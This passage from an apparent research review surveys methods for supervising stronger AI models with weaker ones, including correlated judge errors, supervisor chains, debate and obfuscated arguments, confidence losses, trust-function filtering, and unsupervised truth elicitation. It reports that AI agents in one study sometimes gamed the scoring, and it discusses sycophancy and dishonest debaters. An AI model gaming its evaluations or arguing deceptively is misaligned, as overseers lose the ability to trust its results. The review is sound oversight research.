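The last part of the paper compares 130 models from a public leaderboard. The researchers sorted them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models were all available by early 2025, all the tests were multiple-choice, and the paper does not establish why the errors converge.

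If the trend continues, panels of AI judges will help less than they seem to. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the panel is no more accurate than a single judge, though it may create false confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that AI outputs will be more correlated than people's because models share weights, data and training methods. It adds that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

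### Chains of supervisors

Developers could also close a large gap between supervisor and student in steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues tested this method, which they called bootstrapping. According to the summary of their results in *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), it raised PGR on chess puzzles, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision. Bootstrapping helped little on the language tasks and did not help on the ChatGPT comparisons.

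This fits the results without a chain. In those, a large gap did the most harm in chess and made little difference on the ChatGPT comparisons, so there was less for shorter steps to fix there.

A chain of models, each supervising the next, can remove most errors and still pass on the ones that every model tends to learn. Suppose the first supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Sixty of these errors come from one misconception that every student learns in full. Each student repeats 60% of its supervisor's other errors and, for simplicity, makes no new ones.

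| | First supervisor | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from the misconception | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Other errors | 240 | 144 | 86 | 52 |
| Total | 300 | 204 | 146 | 112 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to almost 89%, but the misconception now causes more than half of the remaining errors, up from a fifth. It is also harder to trace, because the last student learned it from a model that was right about nearly everything else. Short steps could even make such errors easier to pass on, since models close in ability may represent each other's mistakes more easily.

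A critic at each link in the chain would help if at least one of the models recognised the misconception. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. At a fixed difference in ability, debate worked best, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

A chain like this may become normal practice. Kenton and colleagues think using one generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI to develop. Geoffrey Irving gave a similar account of the leading laboratories' plans in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Irving proposed debate as a safety method with two colleagues in 2018 and is now chief scientist of Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. He said nobody knows whether guidance from slightly weaker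 models will keep later ones on course.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can fail even with a judge who has no mistaken beliefs. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the flaw. The honest debater could say only that there must be one somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

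Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving said there is still no good solution to them. If false claims on some subjects are easier to support than to refute, debate will keep rewarding the same wrong answers, and a student can learn them.

Supporters of debate acknowledge that it doesn't fix every flaw in the judge. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, debate would reward the right behaviour only if researchers had a solution to obfuscated arguments, a guarantee that training explores enough options, and "good human input". On this view, the human input must be free of systematic error from the start, and researchers must ensure this by some means other than debate.

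Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's older argument about the strawberry labeller suggests one reason for pessimism. Debate gives the labeller more to look at before she presses the button, but training still rewards whatever makes her press it, which now includes the debaters' arguments.

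Irving is optimistic about what research can achieve but makes no strong claims for existing methods. He told 80,000 Hours that the labs' mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that no oversight method in use definitely works at scale. Current models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy decays, so researchers can learn little from today's experiments about debates between far more capable models. He hopes to find the obstacles in advance, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce them, and then show which training methods avoid them.

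Paul Christiano developed the debate proposal with Irving and later helped define the ELK problem. According to Patel's summary of their interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for exploited rewards will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

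## Which training methods make a student copy fewer errors?

Better oversight can't remove every error from the labels, so researchers have also looked for training methods that stop a student from learning the errors that remain. To reject a wrong label, a method needs other information to compare it with, such as the student's own knowledge, true answers to similar questions, or a description of how the supervisor judges. These methods face their hardest test when the supervisor's errors are easy to predict, as human errors probably will be for a capable model.

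### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues changed the training target so that the student's current answer counts alongside the supervisor's. They call this an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the supervisor's probability for yes, *f* the student's probability for yes, and *f̂* the student's answer rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *f̂*).

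CE is cross-entropy, the −log *p* loss averaged over the probabilities in the target, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. This is the same as training the student towards one blended target:

target = (1 − α)*w* + α*f̂*.

Suppose a student gives the tilt explanation of the seasons an 80% chance of being correct, and its supervisor gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%, which reverses its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training makes the student slightly more confident. Even if the supervisor gave the explanation 0%, the target would be 0.75 and the student would keep its answer.

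Once α reaches 0.5, a weak label can't by itself overturn the student's answer to that question, although training on other questions still can. Burns and colleagues raised α from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the supervisor had the most influence at the start. They also set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the answers in each batch counted as yes, which matched their balanced datasets. Without a rule like this, a student could become confident by answering yes to everything.

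On the language tasks, the method helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The rule about batches also makes the method practical only for questions with a few fixed answers.

Students trained with a confidence loss agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The students also lost less accuracy late in training. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, choosing the stopping point with the true answers instead of the weak labels raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.15 without the confidence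 loss, but by only about 0.05 with it.

Burns and colleagues had less success with general limits on a student's training. They tried stronger penalties on large weights, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training) and LoRA (which restricts fine-tuning to a simple change in each layer's weights), but none helped significantly. Their students were already bad at fitting their supervisors' errors, and the team noted that these limits could matter more for students that are good at it.

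Later tests of the confidence loss, including EleutherAI's, have been less impressive. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement on a test of harmlessness with models from the GPT-2 series. That test used α = 0.2 to limit instability in small batches. In the seasons example, the target would then be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, which would still pull the student over to the supervisor's answer. The low α may therefore explain the small gain as much as the small models do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a variant that adjusts α automatically during training.

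The confidence loss assumes that the student is right more often than its supervisor when they disagree, and that the student hasn't yet learned the supervisor's errors when α becomes large. The second assumption fails if the errors are easy to predict. Average PGR was only 0.046 when every prompt contained the supervisor's answer. The students probably learned to repeat that answer early in training, while α was still small. From then on, *f̂* matched the supervisor's answer, and the extra term made the students more confident in it.

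The method can also preserve a student's own misconceptions. If the student had learned from the internet that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, and its supervisor gave the correct explanation, the blended target would help preserve the wrong answer.

### Preparing the student before it sees any labels

If a student already represents a task clearly, a few labels may be enough for it to identify the right concept, with less need to learn from the supervisor's particular choices. Burns and colleagues therefore tried an extra step on the ChatGPT comparisons, called generative fine-tuning, in which the student first learned to write the dataset's replies without seeing their rankings.

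Extra practice of this kind also helps a model that later trains on true labels, so the team gave the ceiling model the same practice. PGR still rose by about 0.1 to 0.2. When the team also used the true labels to stop training at the best point, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4. A developer without true labels could expect only the rise of 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gain may also come from leakage, because people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, and a student could learn from the quality of those replies.

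Generative fine-tuning relies on the text making the intended concept clearer to the student than the supervisor's errors are, and it doesn't assume which labels are wrong. This is plausible when the errors come from a small model, since they don't appear in the replies, but less so when they come from people, since text that people write or choose can contain their misconceptions and show what impresses them. The experiment used human preferences as ground truth, so it can't separate these effects. If a prompt already contained the supervisor's answer, generative fine-tuning wouldn't make that answer harder to copy.

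### Dropping doubtful labels

Another approach keeps the same training method but removes the labels most likely to be wrong. The simplest filter keeps only the labels the supervisor is most confident in. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20%, which helped when only about 60% of the labels were right but not when 70% to 80% were. Confidence also doesn't reliably reveal misconceptions. The grader is certain that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, so her wrong labels would pass the filter, while correct labels she was unsure about might not.

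*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) replaced the supervisor's confidence with a prediction of whether the supervisor is right. The method has four steps.

1. Have the supervisor, a small language model, answer questions whose true answers are known. Record its internal activations at the last word or word-piece of each answer.
2. Train a small network, the trust function, to predict from those activations whether the answer is right.
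3. Have the supervisor answer new questions from a related test, and use the trust function to score each answer between 0 and 1.
4. Train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

The method depends on activations containing signs of an error that the supervisor's answer doesn't reveal. A trust function's AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The trust functions reached an AUC of about 0.92 on multiple-choice questions, 0.83 on mathematics and 0.91 on chess puzzles.

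The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of the students. In each row, the student trained on the same number of examples regardless of which labels it received.

| Task | Supervisor (score) | Student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| AIME mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
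| MATH problems | Gemma3-1B (43.5) | Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) | OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

True labels were significantly better than trusted ones in only seven of 21 pairings of supervisor and student. Unfiltered labels made the Llama student worse than it was before training, while trusted labels gave it almost the full benefit of true ones. The Llama result also addresses a concern about the other mathematics results, since earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when their rewards are meaningless.

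Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's score before training, which shows the effect of filtering more clearly than PGR does. In the first row, unfiltered labels gave the student 12% of the improvement that true labels gave, and trusted labels gave it 96%. The corresponding PGRs are much closer, at 0.83 and 0.99, because the student was already far ahead of its supervisor before training.

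#### Why did the filtered labels work so well?

Removing errors was only part of the reason the trust function helped. In chess, it also tended to select easier puzzles, which may suit a student that is still learning. To test this, the researchers trained other students on unfiltered labels for puzzles of the same difficulty as the selected ones. Matching the difficulty recovered some of the gain for students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but none for the larger ones.

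Some of the remaining "errors" were also good moves. When the trust function accepted a move that the dataset marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated it above the official answer, and about two thirds of these moves led to a forced win. Replacing the supervisor's moves on the selected puzzles with the official ones changed fewer than 5% of the labels. The largest student's score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%, but stayed well above the 39.9% it reached when trained on official answers to randomly chosen puzzles. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles.

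The multiple-choice results need some caution because the trust function may have seen the answers to some of the test questions during training. It learned from about 100,000 questions in the training set of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then scored answers on five other tests. MMLU's training set contains questions from older tests, including ARC and OpenBookQA. With a Qwen supervisor, the trust function's AUC was at least 0.997 on the two ARC science tests and on OpenBookQA, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA.

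#### Could a filter catch a misconception?

A trust function needs true answers to questions much like the ones the student will train on. One trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions. A trust function may not need many true answers, since 1,000 labelled chess puzzles gave an AUC of 0.84 in one test. But the answers have to cover the supervisor's mistakes. If nobody has true answers about the seasons, or if the answer key contains the same misconception as the grader, the trust function can't learn that the grader is wrong about the seasons.

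A few errors can also do a lot of harm if they follow a pattern. Suppose a filter keeps 2,000 labels, of which 97.5% are right. If the other 50 are scattered across subjects, the student probably won't learn them. But if all 50 repeat the same misconception about the seasons, and no correct labels on that subject remain, the student is likely to learn the misconception. Dropping every label about the seasons would be safer, because the student could then keep whatever it learned about them in pretraining.

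A trust function predicts errors, so with enough true answers, predictable errors should be easier for it to filter out. The main obstacle is that people have no activations to record, so a developer would have to predict their mistakes from other clues, such as the subject, the time they spent or how often they disagreed with one another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

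Deciding how many labels to keep is another practical problem. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers set the number to match how many answers the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. A developer without the true answers couldn't calculate that number. The researchers also tested a more realistic rule, which uses a small sample with known answers to find the lowest trust score at which a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays below a chosen level. With that level set at 10%, the rule kept 16% of the labels, and fewer than one in ten of those were wrong.

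Filtering also improved the chain of supervisors described earlier. In chess, each student supervised the next larger one, and a trust function filtered the labels it provided. The final student scored 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a chain without filtering. Training the trust functions required true answers at every step, so this chain could correct errors that would have passed through a chain with true answers only at the start.

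### Modelling the supervisor's errors

Filtering out doubtful labels also discards any useful information they may contain. Another approach is to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of question and correct its labels accordingly. AI agents found a method of this kind in the study that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026. It is called the EM posterior method, after expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that estimates hidden quantities, in this case the true answers, by alternating between two guesses.

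The task was to choose the better of two chat replies, A or B. The method works as follows.

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its average preference is the starting estimate, or prior.
2. Describe each comparison by the supervisor's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varied with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
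3. Fit a formula that predicts, from these features, how often the supervisor chooses A when A is better and how often it chooses A when B is better. The best formula is the one that makes the supervisor's actual labels most probable, so this step uses no true answers.
4. Combine the prior and the formula by Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
5. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to repeat steps 3 and 4, and do this twice.

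Suppose the student gives an 80% chance that A is better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the formula implies that the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time on comparisons like this one, the corrected probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The new label favours A, although the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were wrong only 10% of the time, the probability for A would fall to 0.31 and the new label would favour B. The confidence loss uses the same weight α for every question, whereas this method gives the supervisor's label more weight where the supervisor seems reliable.

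The method assumes that the student's initial predictions are informative and that the two models make different mistakes. If the student shared the supervisor's mistake and gave the correct answer, A, only a 30% chance, the supervisor's label of B would lower that to 16%, even after accounting for the supervisor's 30% error rate. The method would treat the two models' agreement as evidence that the label was right.

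In principle, a method that models a supervisor's errors could correct the predictable ones. If a supervisor is always wrong about the seasons, a formula that included the subject of each question could discount or even reverse her labels on that subject. The agents' formula couldn't do this because its features measured only confidence and agreement. Even with better features, the labels alone don't show whether the supervisor or the student is wrong when they disagree. The formula has to rely on the student's prior for that, so it would work best on misconceptions the student doesn't share.

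#### What else did the agents find?

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, with two small Qwen models as supervisor and student. The agents worked in separate computing environments but shared findings and code, and a remote server returned the PGR of each attempt. Researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat preferences by tuning existing methods. The agents raised it to 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

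The researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from. When they left these directions out, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Several of the methods the agents found from different starting points are variations on choosing or adjusting labels.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| EM posterior | Corrects each label with an estimate of the supervisor's reliability | 0.78 |
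| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the labels that fit best with how the student groups the examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Weakens the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |

(Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, relied partly on a consistency-based probe of the student's activations.)

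Overlap density and epiplexity both treat a label as more trustworthy if it fits a pattern the student can learn. This works when the supervisor's errors look like noise to the student, but if the errors are easy to predict, the methods could favor the wrong labels. The grader's labels on the seasons follow a simple rule and agree with one another, so these methods would tend to keep them and discard her careless slips. The supervisor in this study was always a small model, so the results don't show how the methods would perform on human misconceptions.

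The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so the 0.97 partly reflects fitting to the test. The agents also sometimes gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker for code.

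Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production preference data and training systems. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team had asked it to answer only with a single letter, A or B, and suspects that letting it reason first might have drawn out more of its knowledge. The result still shows how much the method depends on the prior, since the corrected labels stay close to the supervisor's when the student has no clear preference.

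The agents needed true answers to score their attempts in this kind of search, just as Chen and colleagues' agents later needed benchmarks to work on sycophancy. A developer could use agents to find methods on tasks with known answers, then apply those methods to tasks where the answers are unknown. But the mixed results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that a high PGR on one task is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

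### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) lets the student learn the supervisor's errors but ties them to a description of the evaluator, whereas the methods above try to keep the errors out. During training, each prompt includes a label that describes who will judge the answer and how. At deployment, developers use a label that describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the student will work out what such an evaluator would reward.

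They tested this on sycophancy. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each prompt also stated the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which corresponded to a number *s* in the reward.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
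| User is wrong | *s* | 1 |

Accepting a wrong answer earns more than rejecting it when *s* is 1.5, shown as 100%, and less when *s* is 0.5, shown as 33%. Training used values between these two. At deployment the label was 0%, which the model had never seen. The researchers compared this method with training without labels and with training on shuffled labels that no longer matched the reward. They ran each version nine times with different random seeds.

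| | Wrongly accepted the user's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The first column appears to count the wrong answers the model accepted as a share of all questions. Since the user was wrong on only half of the questions, the model without labels accepted nearly every wrong answer. The correct labels cut this rate by more than half on average, but the runs differed greatly. In six of the nine, the model learned to follow the label. In the other three, it stayed about as sycophantic as before training.

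This is a promising result on a task where copying is easy, because the user's answer appears in every prompt. But the test was easier than the one in which Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's view to the prompt, because their labels always rewarded agreement. Here, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it whenever the suggestibility label was below 67%, as it was in half of the training examples. The model therefore had plenty of practice contradicting users when the label was low, and only had to extend that pattern to a label of zero.

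The comparison also favoured the new method because accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average over the whole range of *s*, the same as rejecting it. Training therefore didn't reward a model that couldn't see the labels for becoming less sycophantic. The researchers also chose which saved version of the model to use by testing the versions at a label of 17%, outside the training range. That requires a reward that reflects a strict evaluator, which developers wouldn't have on questions nobody can judge.

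Harris and colleagues ran a second experiment in which none of the training data showed the desired behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from two progressive and two conservative points of view, each labelled, and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training on the same data without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on biased data.

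#### Would this work for a mistake that every rater makes?

The method assumes that a developer can describe the feedback more accurately than they can give it, which is often true. A developer may not know which programs their reviewers misjudged, but they can write that each reviewer had ten minutes and ran only a few simple tests. A model that understands people well could use this description to predict the reviewers' mistakes, which would help it separate those mistakes from the truth.

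One objection that Harris and colleagues discuss is that a description of the raters can be wrong, just as a rating can. A developer who doesn't know that the raters share a misconception can't mention it, and might describe them as careful experts. If the raters believed that Earth's changing distance from the sun causes the seasons, the model would then learn that careful experts reward that explanation.

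The model might also use the label to infer who is really judging it. If every evaluator in training had the misconception, the model could reasonably conclude that the "perfect" evaluator named at deployment has it too, or doesn't exist. Harris and colleagues expect a model to take such labels somewhat seriously, but they are uncertain.

A developer could make the label more meaningful by including questions with checkable answers in training. These would be labeled as judged by a program that has the correct answer, and the rest as judged by people. In deployment, the developer would use the first label for every question. Training would then include real examples from an evaluator that people can't mislead. It is uncertain whether this would lead the model to report its own knowledge on questions that no program can check. It might answer as an all-knowing judge would, or it might give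 the answers people usually believe. Christiano and colleagues raised the same uncertainty about training a reporter on easy cases.

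## Can the truth be drawn out of a model without a supervisor's labels?

A student can't copy mistakes from labels it never sees. If it already has the knowledge to answer hard questions, developers may be able to draw that knowledge out without relying on a supervisor's judgement of those questions. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels and searches for answers that are consistent with each other. *Easy-to-hard training* uses labels only for questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that the student will then answer harder ones truthfully. Both methods could still lead the student to give the supervisor's beliefs instead of the truth, because those beliefs are also fairly consistent and match the truth on easy questions.

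### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a year before Burns co-wrote the weak-to-strong study. CCS relies on the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The team reasoned that few other features inside a model behave this way, so a signal that does may represent truth. The method has five steps.

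1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its internal activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the clearest difference within a pair would be the final word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into the probability that each version is true, *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>.
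5. Average *p*<sub>yes</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>, and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Training the probe requires no labels. It minimises the average over all questions of

[*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>)]² + [the smaller of *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub>]².

Suppose the probe gives "The Earth's tilt causes the seasons" a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.2. The loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that gave both 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, but the second term would raise its loss to 0.25, so training favors probes that give one statement a high probability and the other a low one. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so a high probability could mean either true or false. The team therefore scored each probe under both readings and reported the higher accuracy. They also described a way to choose between the readings without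 labels.

Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers. This misled only UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate when applied to the same model (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so UnifiedQA seems to have kept knowledge that its answers no longer reflected. However, a series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the wrong answers did.

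### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models write their own training labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives each set the score

α × (sum of ln *P*(label | its question and all the other labelled questions)) − number of contradictions,

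where α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 90% after seeing the other 99, the sum is −10.5. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises, so that it gives each one 50%, the sum is −69.3. Giving every question the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. The search runs as follows.

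1. Give random labels to a few questions, typically eight.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and have the model label it with the other labelled questions in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
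5. When the search ends, fine-tune the model on the labels.

The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with that of CCS and of fine-tuning on labels from outside the model. These labels are the true answers for the first two tasks and crowd workers' judgements for the third.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
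| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which chat reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The team also tried a task that models do better than people. Given a blog post by a man and another by a woman, the model had to say which one the man wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached about 80% with either ICM labels or true labels. The annotators' labels produced significantly worse results, so relying on human supervision here would have left much of the model's ability unused.

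ICM failed on a preference the model had no way to guess. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than chance. A few labels from a person with that preference could have revealed it. Developers who discard a supervisor's labels to avoid her mistakes therefore also lose information about her legitimate preferences.

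In a larger trial, the team used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so any misconception that model had learned would have affected the comparison.

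#### Why does coherence help?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that ICM, debate and similar methods favour the answers that are jointly most probable under the pretrained model, which are also the answers that take the fewest bits to describe in that model's terms. This acts as a preference for simplicity and guards against fitting noise. But a popular misconception may also be simple in the terms of a model trained on human writing.

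The errors in ICM's labels are probably ones the model would have made anyway, so the labels would score high on the δ statistic and couldn't correct the model's misconceptions. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors.

#### A less favourable re-test

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) found that much simpler methods nearly match ICM. On the mathematics and chat tasks, fine-tuning the model on its own first answers, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well. On the blog posts, the model was already right about 75% of the time when asked directly, before any fine-tuning. This was about 10 points higher than in the original study, so most of the model's advantage over people on this task didn't depend on ICM.

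They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the chat task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. A developer without true answers wouldn't have known when to stop. Even where unsupervised methods matched true labels, they did so only with small training sets. With all the available labels, fine-tuning on true answers gained roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing. (The team didn't test ICM itself at that scale.)

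Their criticism of the TruthfulQA result matters most here because that test is about misconceptions. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. If the model recognised one answer as plainly false, the rule could reveal that others were false too. Some of the 90.9% may come from this leak.

### Does knowledge survive beneath learned errors?

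Elicitation can recover the truth from a model only if the model still represents it after training on a supervisor's mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then used linear probes to look for the correct answers in the models' activations while the models were giving Bob's wrong answers.

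AUC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The model's own output has a lower AUC when the prompt mentions Bob than when the model is answering truthfully, and the best probe recovered 89% of that gap. On questions harder than those used to train it, the probe recovered 75%.

So a model can learn to give wrong answers and still represent the right ones. But the experiment made this outcome likely, because the models had to give the right answers whenever Bob was absent. A student whose grader is always wrong about the seasons would have no such need to keep the tilt explanation. The best probe, unlike CCS, was also trained on labelled pairs of statements, so a developer would still need some true answers.

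There is some evidence that ordinary training leaves the relevant signal in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes fitted to base models also worked on their post-trained versions. This doesn't show that a belief survives training that contradicts it.

### Prominent features other than truth

A probe trained for consistency may learn a feature other than truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no features of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. A probe can output *p*<sub>yes</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>no</sub> = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and it is always confident, so its loss is zero. Which feature CCS finds depends on what is prominent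 in the model's activations, and that may not be truth.

The team demonstrated this with film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy at separating positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly. They then replaced the word with the opinion of Alice, described in the prompt as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes tracked Alice's opinion of the film instead of the review's sentiment.

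In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes then had to classify a new text on which she had given no opinion. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. Two other unsupervised methods remained accurate, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most.

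Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Still, they expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because a capable model probably represents what many kinds of people believe, and those beliefs will pass the tests too.

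#### Tests on more realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models, including CCS, PCA, a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting feeds a model's answers back to it as examples and produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. In each test, a distracting feature competed with the one the researchers wanted.

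| What the model had to judge | Distracting feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two mathematics solutions is right | A professor's stated answer, which matches one of them at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| The same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Most stayed within 5 points |
| The same | A different tense in one solution | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Whether a political statement is true | Whether it is left-wing | All methods except combinations of PCA probes followed politics more than truth |
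| Whether an online comment is sexually explicit | Whether it is toxic | All except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least as closely |

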